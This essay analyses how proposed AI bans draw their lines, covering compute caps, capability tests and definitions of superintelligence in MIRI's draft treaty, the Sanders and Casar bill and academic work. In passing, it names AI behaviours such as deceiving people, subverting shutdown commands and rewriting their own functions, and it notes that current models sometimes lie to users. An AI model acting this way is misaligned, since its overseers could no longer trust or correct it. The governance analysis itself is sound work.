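# Defining what a global AI ban forbids: compute thresholds, capability tests and definitions of superintelligence

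## What a line for an AI ban has to do

A global AI ban is a proposed agreement among governments to stop anyone, including companies, armies and universities, from building AI systems beyond a certain point. Its supporters fear that people could lose control of such systems, or that someone could use them to kill very large numbers of people. The ban needs a clause that lets developers determine which systems it covers. That clause is hard to write because the danger lies in what a future system might do, which nobody can measure directly.

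Drafters have tried three kinds of line. A compute threshold caps the amount of computation used to build a system. A capability threshold caps what the system can do in tests. A verbal definition describes the forbidden system in words, usually as "superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, centred its draft agreement on a compute limit of 10^24 operations. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, relies on a verbal definition, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

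How to word a limit on AI became a public question in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people eventually signed. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, that month. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause but named no measure of power. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) responded to the complaint that nobody knew what the phrase meant. It said that most researchers saw the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. Elsewhere it described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different property. A rival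 lab could not have looked up GPT-4's training computation either. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has only secondhand reports of it, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* classes the figure as "speculative", meaning that it could be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction. In March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US Senate bill, still quoted the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4".

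### How developers build and test a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. After each batch of predictions, a program measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed, until it follows instructions, writes usable code and uses tools. Running the finished model is called inference and does not change the parameters.

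One addition or multiplication of decimal numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total FLOP spent on training a model is its training compute. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. An NVIDIA A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, as Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a week would take more than five thousand such chips running at full speed.

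This count excludes the compute used for inference. A single answer takes very little, but according to the law journal article, a widely used model can, over time, use far more compute for inference than it did for training.

Some capability tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Others are practical tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. The score also depends on the testers, who may get much more out of the model with better prompts, more tools or more time. They call this effort elicitation.

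### Three questions, and when each line applies

A line for an AI ban has to meet three requirements. It has to stay precise, so that it covers the same systems in ten years as on the day of signing. It has to be hard to reinterpret, so that a government that wants a forbidden system can't easily argue that its own project falls outside the ban. And an outsider has to be able to check it, such as an inspector from a rival country who isn't allowed to see the code.

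A line can meet one requirement well and another badly. "10^24 FLOP" will mean the same number of operations in 2036, but developers will be able to build more capable systems with it, because better methods reach the same capability with less compute (algorithmic progress).

The lines also differ in when they can be applied, which matters more for a ban than for a duty to file reports. Developers can calculate training compute before a run begins, from the planned size of the model and the planned amount of text. Heim and Koessler point out that they have every reason to do so anyway, since a leading run needs tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. During the run, a company that rents out the chips can watch the total rise toward the limit without seeing the model or its data. Capability testers can examine partly trained versions during the run, but before it starts they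 have only a forecast, and once it ends the forbidden system may already exist. A verbal definition can in principle apply at any moment, but before training an enforcer would have to judge a developer's plans and intentions, and after training the forbidden system may already exist.

### Rules, standards and proxies

Legal theorists have long described this choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule. Legislators decide in advance what is allowed, and a driver can check the speedometer. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. It is quick to write, but the driver, the police officer and the judge each have to work out what speed was reasonable on that road in that weather.

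Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, put the distinction in economic terms. For Kaplow, the difference is whether the law gets its content before people act, as with a rule, or after, as with a standard. Rules usually cost more to make, while standards usually cost more to interpret and apply. When people can find out at little cost how a rule applies to what they plan to do, they are more likely to act as the law intends than under a standard whose content is settled only after they act.

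A standard works tolerably well on the roads because a court eventually rules on what it requires, later drivers can follow the ruling, and one bad driver does not end the road system. Between states there is often no court with the power to rule, so each government would decide for itself what "superintelligent" means, and a single wrong answer might lead to the disaster the ban is meant to prevent. The advantage of a standard is that its drafters don't have to know in advance where the danger lies, as a rule's drafters do. If someone found a way to build a superintelligence with a hundredth of the compute that the drafters had in mind, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit it and a ban on "superintelligence" would not.

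Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be, which helps in classifying capability thresholds. "No system may score above 60% on these twelve tests, run in this way" is a complicated rule. "No system may be capable of giving serious help to a bomb-maker" also concerns capability, but it is a standard, because someone must later decide what counts as serious help.

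A compute threshold uses training compute, which can be measured, as a proxy for the danger that drafters care about. Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Since none of these three links is tight, they call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk. A threshold can be both over-inclusive, catching harmless systems such as a very large model that only forecasts the weather, and under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones such as a small model that specialises in designing viruses. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous systems but also more harmless ones.

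Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and that more severe and final legal consequences call for better proxies. A ban is about as severe and final as consequences get, so their argument counts against basing one on compute alone. Supporters of a ban can reply that missing a dangerous system is worse than catching a harmless one. Someone who thinks one missed system could be fatal will choose a low threshold and accept that it also catches harmless models. The strength of this reply depends on how many harmless models the threshold catches and whether governments would keep tolerating their loss.

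### Counting training compute

For a standard language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the sum is short:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or another 4. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines to help developers tell whether their models cross the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Two of its worked examples show why "larger than GPT-4" was a poor substitute for a compute limit. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. One with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23, about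 1.7 times as much.

An imaginary model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13) would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP to train. That is nine times a threshold of 10^24 FLOP but 10% below a threshold of 10^25, so a ban would forbid the model at the first threshold and allow it at the second.

That tenth is easily lost. The formula covers pretraining, and drafters have to decide what else to count. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, would count only pretraining, partly because post-training then usually took around 1% as much compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, leaving aside a small robotics model. The Commission counts post-training as well. The total also depends on the model's architecture. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and Epoch AI counts only those.

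| Version of the imaginary model | Total FLOP | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.0 × 10^24 | forbidden | allowed |
| With post-training at 1% | 9.1 × 10^24 | forbidden | allowed |
| With post-training at 14% | 1.03 × 10^25 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Mixture of experts, a tenth of the parameters active | 9.0 × 10^23 | allowed | allowed |

The Commission wants developers to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, including data they discard. If a model writes 100 practice texts and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The Commission leaves out failed experiments and, when a developer trains a new model to imitate a "parent" model (distillation), the compute behind the parent. The exemption for parent models does little harm in a law about paperwork and risk assessments. In a ban, it would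 let developers keep using a parent model built before the ban to pass its abilities on to new models that stay under the limit.

An outsider who does not know the number of parameters or tokens can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Epoch AI puts this share, the utilisation, at 30 to 50% for large runs. Ten thousand A100s at 40% would train the imaginary model in about twelve weeks. If an inspector can confirm the chips and the weeks but has to guess the utilisation, the total could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 (at 30%) to 1.1 × 10^25 (at 50%), so the inspector cannot tell whether the developer broke a limit of 10^25. The developer's own figure may not resolve this either, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. The uncertainty would not matter for this model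 under a limit of 10^24, but it would for a model estimated at 9 × 10^23.

### The same model under a test and a definition

Suppose the treaty has a capability threshold instead: no model may complete, unaided, half of a set of research tasks that would each take a skilled programmer a week. Knowing that the imaginary model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is not enough to tell whether it is legal. If its developers trained it on code and scientific papers and then on research problems, it might finish 60% of the tasks. If they used the same compute to train it on chat in forty languages, it might finish 10%. The treaty would forbid the first version and allow the second, although a compute limit would treat them alike. Whether a single version is legal could also depend on how it is tested. It might finish 40% of the tasks when testers simply hand them over, and 55% when they add tools and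 allow several attempts, so the drafters would have to write into the treaty how hard the testers must try.

With a verbal definition, the dispute is over what the words mean. According to Cappelletti, the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The imaginary model might write better proofs than almost any mathematician but lose track of a long project that an ordinary office manager would keep in order. Whether it exceeds human cognitive ability depends on which humans and which abilities the reader has in mind, and a government that owns the model will have a view on both. Changing "exceeds" to "matches or exceeds" would extend the ban to a model that is as good as a competent professional at everything and better at nothing. The clause about destroying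 humanity avoids the comparison with people, but nobody can test that capability directly. Officials would have to infer it from smaller tests, and would need to agree on which tests to run and what scores to worry about.

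## How proposed bans word their limits

A developer accused of breaking an AI ban would have better legal arguments about the wording around a compute threshold than about the number itself. Its lawyer could dispute what counts as one training run, which projects are exempt, or who may move the limit. MIRI's draft agreement and the Sanders and Casar bill both leave plenty of wording to dispute because each combines several kinds of limit. MIRI's draft starts with numbers and uses words to cover what they miss, while the bill starts with words and adds a number.

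### Compute caps

The simplest proposal is a compute cap alone. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision bans the development of AI systems above a compute threshold that the parties agree on. Governments could accept the principle of a cap before agreeing on the figure, which may be easier than settling both at once. But the cap prohibits nothing until the parties set the threshold, so a government that dislikes the ban can stall the talks over the figure.

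*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets numerical limits. Under the draft, a coalition led by the US and China would restrict AI training and some AI research until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) covers the draft's fifteen articles.

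Article I follows the opening of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signatories promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and not to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". If a treaty relied on those words alone, an accused developer could defend itself by showing that people still keep up with its AI at a single task.

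The draft relies mostly on three training compute thresholds. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report the code, the data and the estimated FLOP, and get approval from both US and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft forbids post-training above 10^23 FLOP and all training above 10^24 FLOP.

These limits are low. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, and the draft would have forbidden all of them. It would also have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues prefer to err on the low side because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous system. They also expect better methods to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. They want to stop development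 before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, which would come earlier than superintelligence. The draft's limits therefore apply even if a developer can show that its model is harmless.

People could go on using existing models, which explains why post-training needs a separate, lower limit. Someone who already has DeepSeek-R1 can add as much as 10^23 FLOP of post-training, or 2.5% of the original total, without repeating the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train it. A developer might also split the work into twelve rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Each round would stay under the monitoring limit, but together they come to 1.08 × 10^23, which is over the ban's limit. The limit works only if inspectors add up all the post-training anyone has done on the same model, including earlier owners.

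Developers could also argue about what counts as one operation. Chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but roughly twice as fast to process. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate what training runs cost. A developer that trains this way could claim that each operation is half a FLOP and halve its reported total, so a treaty has to count every operation as one FLOP, whatever its precision.

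### Why the draft covers clusters of 16 chips

The draft also limits hardware. Signatories have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that inspectors can monitor. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10^16, and the time to reach each training limit follows by division:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or just over a week

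| Limit in the draft | What the draft does above it | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, any training | requires approval and monitoring | 1 week | 2.5 weeks |
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training | forbids it | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP, any training | forbids it | 2 years | 5 years |

Someone who stays just under the draft's 16-chip limit, outside any monitored facility, would need two years of continuous computing to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations, and more likely five. If the draft exempted clusters of up to 1,000 chips, a hidden run could reach that total in 12 days. If it covered single chips, inspectors would have to track an enormous number of small owners. A 16-chip cluster is about the size of one at a well-funded university lab, according to MIRI, and cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

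The 10^24 limit is much harder to break with unregistered chips than the two limits below it. With 15 unregistered chips, a developer could pass 10^22 in about eight days at full speed, so the duty to report smaller runs depends partly on developers' honesty. The post-training limit of 10^23 would worry an enforcer most, because the same 15 chips could pass it in about eleven weeks and their owner could start from a capable model that already exists.

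The treaty's coverage also depends on how it defines "cluster". MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a university computer room with 60 good PCs might hold as many as 20 H100-equivalents. Whether the treaty covers that room depends on how closely the machines must be connected to count as a cluster. If the definition requires a very fast connection, developers could avoid it by spreading chips across several sites. Ten groups of 15 chips in ten cities, working together over the internet without losing speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in eleven weeks. Developers can't yet assume that such an arrangement would run at full speed, and the draft restricts research into distributed training to keep it that way.

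### Limits on research

Better methods weaken a fixed cap, so Article VIII of the draft also restricts research. It covers distributed training, more efficient AI chips and ways of manufacturing them. It also covers training methods for general-purpose systems that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to build such systems. The draft permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

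"Dramatically" is open to interpretation. If a laboratory published a method that cut training compute by 30%, its lawyer could reasonably call it an ordinary improvement. Seven such improvements in a row, none of which need look dramatic, would cut compute to about 8% of the original amount (0.7^7). A run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what had taken more than 10^25. The permission for scientific discovery causes a similar problem, since a general-purpose model that reads papers and plans experiments is useful for both chemistry and AI research.

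Under MIRI's proposal, officials would decide case by case which research to restrict. A Research Controls division, staffed by representatives of each signatory, would keep the list of restricted topics up to date. It could place a topic under review or prohibit it. Signatories could not conduct, assist or share prohibited research. MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it. In the terms of the rules and standards debate, Article VIII is a standard interpreted by a regulator, which is better than one that each government interprets for itself. However, the regulator would still have to judge research whose importance may become clear only years later.

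### Who can change MIRI's numbers

The draft lets the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, update the FLOP thresholds. The body could test new models to see whether the limits still make sense, and it could pause a monitored run if it found something alarming. Its Director-General could change a key threshold in an emergency, but the change would last at most thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the US and China, and decide unanimously. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

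Scher and colleagues argue that keeping this group small makes the agreement quick to adapt. That is true when both governments want the same change, but either one can veto it. Suppose better methods make 10^23 FLOP as dangerous as 10^24 used to be, and the technical body lowers the limit. A government with a valuable project under way at 5 × 10^23 can veto the change and continue legally, though an emergency order would delay the project by a month. Either government can also veto an increase. The limit will therefore probably stay where it is while methods improve, so the starting number matters more than one would expect from the amendment procedure.

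The same two governments would judge accusations. According to MIRI's summary, a signatory has five days to answer an inquiry, and the council approves short-notice inspections and confirms violations. Because the council acts only by consensus, it would struggle to confirm a violation by one of its members. The draft partly compensates by committing both countries to run their own intelligence operations, and by letting states act against a violator with sanctions or, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military force.

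Article XII, which allows these measures, requires "credible evidence" of attempts to develop superintelligence, so the draft's most serious measures depend on its vaguest term. A government caught running 5 × 10^24 FLOP could admit the run but say it was building a weather model or a translator. To close this gap, a treaty has to presume that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner says. The technical body can also authorise specialised runs, for instance for narrow safety or medical purposes, and an accused government would first try to claim that exemption.

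### The Statement on Superintelligence and the UK bill

The best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, sets no numerical limit. The Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025, and its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes leading AI companies as aiming to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

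Each qualifier in that description would help a defendant. A system might beat everybody at most kinds of work, but by a margin too small to count as significant. It might beat most people by a wide margin but lose to a few specialists, and so not outperform all humans. The conditions for lifting the ban are just as loose, since the statement names nobody to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. Loose wording is acceptable in a public appeal, which has to be short enough for people with different views to sign. But legislators who copied it into a law would still have to do nearly all the drafting, and scholars who have tried to define superintelligence more exactly disagree with one another.

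In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the UK and the US that would ban superintelligent AI. If both countries enacted bans, British and American judges would interpret the laws separately, and a system could be legal in one country and criminal in the other. That might be tolerable for most products, but the looser definition would determine how well both countries were protected from a system that could escape its developers' control.

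### How the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026. The ban would be permanent. One clause of the bill's definition of superintelligence compares a system with human beings, and another covers the ability to destroy or disempower humanity.

Descriptions of the comparison clause in the Sanders bill differ. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes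 a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", with no mention of domains.

A court would apply the text of the Act, not a summary, but the variants show how much a few words can change what is banned. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly equals people across most cognitive tasks, falls under "match" but not under "exceed". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) follows the usual convention, in which superintelligence is a step beyond AGI. "A broad range" is also a lower threshold than "most". Programming, translation, law exams and medical questions make up a fairly broad range, and a model could match professionals in all of them while failing at most of what people do in an ordinary week. A prosecutor could make a serious case against models already on sale if the wording were "match" and "a broad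 range", but the case would be much harder with "exceed" and "most", because the defence would ask for a complete list of domains.

The sponsors' summary includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the required level. Without this clause, a developer could stop just short of that level and leave customers to make the final changes. The clause also raises the question of for whom the modification must be easy. A laboratory with thousands of chips can make changes in a week that a small company could never make. A method that nobody knows today may also be routine next year, so a model could become illegal without its owner changing anything.

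The takeover clause sets a lower bar than its catastrophic language suggests, because the sponsors' summary counts "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as disempowering humanity. Undermining a government is much easier than ending human control of the world. Foreign intelligence services try to do it every year, and a prosecutor could argue that a model able to run a damaging propaganda campaign qualifies. The sponsors also hope the bill will become the basis for a global ban, but they would have to remove the phrase first, because China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that singles out one government for protection.

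Stan reports that the bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department. MIRI's limit on training is ten times lower and has no such end point. The pause would not cover a model below the bill's threshold, but the bill could still forbid that model because of what it can do.

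### The precursor traits, and whether today's models have them

The widest part of the bill deals with systems that are not yet superintelligent. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November 2026 that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, any one of which is enough. Between them, news reports and the sponsors' descriptions name the following abilities:

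1. automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
2. getting around restrictions to hack into computers
3. helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
4. deceiving humans
5. modifying its own functions
6. subverting commands to shut down, which Sanders's office names among the outlawed abilities and which is probably the remaining item on the list

Reason magazine objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' own press release, in which they say that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. If so, the companies that make those models would be committing a crime on the day the law took effect. A defence lawyer would reply that a press release is not evidence of what a particular model can do. The objection therefore depends on whether today's models have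 these traits, and the evidence is strongest for their ability to automate AI research.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The defence would say that doing a quarter of the work is not automating "the process". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in late November, points out that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The prosecution would answer that a factory with robots on a quarter of its assembly line has automated part of its production, and that the bill requires only the capacity to automate, which a model may have before its developer makes full use of it.

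"Greatly accelerate" may be easier to prove. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if that is right, AI alone made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. The figure would be at least 2 times at the top of the range and at least 1.15 times at the bottom, which few people would call "greatly".

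A prosecutor could also use a threshold from Anthropic's safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company defines as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. Anthropic's statement to investors would make it awkward for the company to tell a jury that the acceleration is not great.

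The deception trait is even easier to establish. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, and almost any chatbot will write a convincing lie when asked. A poker program that bluffs also deceives its opponents. Its owner could argue that the general test excludes it because bluffing at cards could never lead to superintelligence. The prosecution would reply that Congress settled the matter by putting deception on the list. The judge's ruling would determine whether the bill covers a few dozen leading models or a large part of the software industry.

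The trait about modifying functions could describe a coding agent that rewrites the program it runs in or, far more importantly, a model that retrains itself. The weapons trait is a matter of degree, because a search engine also helps a would-be bomb-maker. The shutdown trait is the only one on the list that directly addresses the sponsors' fear of losing control, and a laboratory could design an experiment to test for it.

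Reason's objection is therefore correct on the wording, at least for the leading models and probably for many lesser ones. A defence lawyer would still have one good argument from the sponsors' summary, which says the new department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" such as subverting shutdown commands. Supervising that removal would be odd if owning a system with those capabilities were already a crime. Stan also describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests monitoring rather than prohibition. A better draft would make clear whether it bans these systems or regulates them, perhaps by giving owners a fixed period in which to report a trait and remove it.

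The penalties create serious risks for developers who are unsure what the law forbids. People who break it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer may be reckless in this sense if it trains a model without knowing whether the model will learn to deceive people or attack computers, since these abilities often appear during training without anyone aiming for them.

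### The case for a broad ban, and Casar's narrower one

The sponsors might not regard covering today's models as a mistake. In remarks released by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar said that in four years the industry had gone from the first ChatGPT to "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". Sanders said the aim was to ban systems that "humanity cannot fully control". On that view, the danger has already begun, and a law that applied only to plainly superintelligent systems would come too late. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced.

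Another argument for wording a ban broadly is that nobody knows which ability will prove decisive, so a list of six early signs is more likely to include it than a single definition of the finished system. Cappelletti quotes supporters of the bill at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

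The broad wording and the reassurance do not fit together well. A hospital that uses a leading general-purpose model to search for drugs possesses a model that can deceive people. If prosecutors charged everyone in that position, Congress would probably repeal the law within months. If they charged only some, their choices would determine what the law forbids in practice. A company with good connections in Washington would prefer that to a numerical limit. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but, as Roll Call reported, said that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

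In November, a day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted a narrower proposal, "Ban RSI". RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to S. 5493. But Reason found that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, which never defines it.

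The definition would have to specify how much human involvement keeps a project legal. AISI notes that people often use the term for full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. A ban on full automation would be precise but easy to avoid, since a laboratory could keep one employee to approve the AI's plans. A ban on letting AI do more than half of the research would restrict companies sooner, perhaps very soon if AI's share of the research at Anthropic keeps rising as it did in the spring and summer of 2026. But someone would have to measure that share, and a company could get different results by counting hours, tasks or lines of code.

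An RSI ban also restricts who does the research, whereas MIRI's limits restrict which research anyone may do. If ten thousand human researchers found a way to train a superintelligence with little compute, the RSI ban would not apply to them. Its supporters could answer that the main worry is speed, because a self-improving system might advance faster than governments can react, while human researchers leave more time to notice.

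| Text | What triggers the ban | Words or numbers left open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | training compute above an agreed cap | the cap itself | the parties, in negotiation |
| MIRI's draft, training | post-training above 10^23 FLOP, any training above 10^24 | which projects are "narrow" safety or medical work | the technical body, subject to veto by the US or China |
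| MIRI's draft, research | work that advances AI "toward" superintelligence or saves much compute | "significantly", "dramatically" | the technical body's Research Controls division |
| Statement on Superintelligence | developing superintelligence | "significantly", "essentially all", "broad scientific consensus" | nobody named |
| S. 5493, definition | doing better than people, or being able to disempower humanity | "match" or "exceed", "a broad range" or "most", "undermining" | the new department and the courts |
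| S. 5493, precursor traits | showing any one of six traits | "could lead to", "greatly", what counts as deception | the new department, prosecutors and juries |
| S. 5493, pause | training with 10^25 operations or more | when the department is fully staffed and its rules are clear | the new department |
| Casar's narrower bill | recursive self-improvement | how much human involvement keeps a project legal | Congress, when it drafts the bill |

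## Definitions of superintelligence compared

These bills and treaties borrow the idea of superintelligence from researchers, who defined it to make predictions or chart progress, not to determine criminal liability. Each of the researchers' definitions specifies a person or group to compare AI with, a range of tasks, and, at least by implication, whether untapped ability counts or only what a system has already shown. A ban that used one of these definitions would adopt all three choices.

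### Good and Bostrom

The best-known early definition comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition compares the machine with one person at a time, the cleverest at each activity, and the word "can" means that potential is enough. Read literally, it has the same loophole as "all cognitive tasks" in MIRI's draft, because a machine falls outside the definition if some clever person can match it at one activity.

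Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and begin what people now call recursive self-improvement. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument depends only on the machine's ability to design other machines. A machine that outclassed every engineer at designing computers but wrote worse poetry than a good poet could set off the same explosion without being ultraintelligent. A ban that copied Good's definition would therefore permit a machine that is dangerous by his own argument.

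Good also expected the gap between ordinary human ability and ultraintelligence to be small. He thought it fairly probable that if a machine of ordinary human ability could be built, an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money. If he was right, a ban that starts at "far surpass" leaves very little room for error.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the test in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" lets a machine qualify even if it is weak in a few domains. But the definition doesn't specify which humans to compare it with. A model that greatly exceeds the average adult at nearly every kind of written work may already be close to qualifying, while one that greatly exceeds the best specialist in nearly every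 field is much further off. It is also unclear whose interest counts, and whether "performance" means what a system has done or what it would do if asked. These ambiguities matter little in a book about the long-run future, but two honest judges using Bostrom's definition could disagree by years about when the first superintelligence arrived.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, places AI systems on a grid of performance and generality, where generality is either narrow or general. For every level above "Emerging", the performance scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of fluent adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the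 99th. "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans.

"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, classifies AI systems in a grid by their performance and by whether they are narrow or general. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, even if it does far better on a few. Superintelligence is a general system rated "Superhuman". AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, so a ban based on the grid would not cover it. A system can qualify by demonstrating its abilities in tests, even if nobody has put it to work.

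Random sampling can test every percentile except the top one, which requires a system to beat everyone. If a system beats all 300 people in a random sample, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it would beat at least 99% of the population sampled. To show that it would beat everyone, testers would have to find the best person in the world at each task and persuade them to take part.

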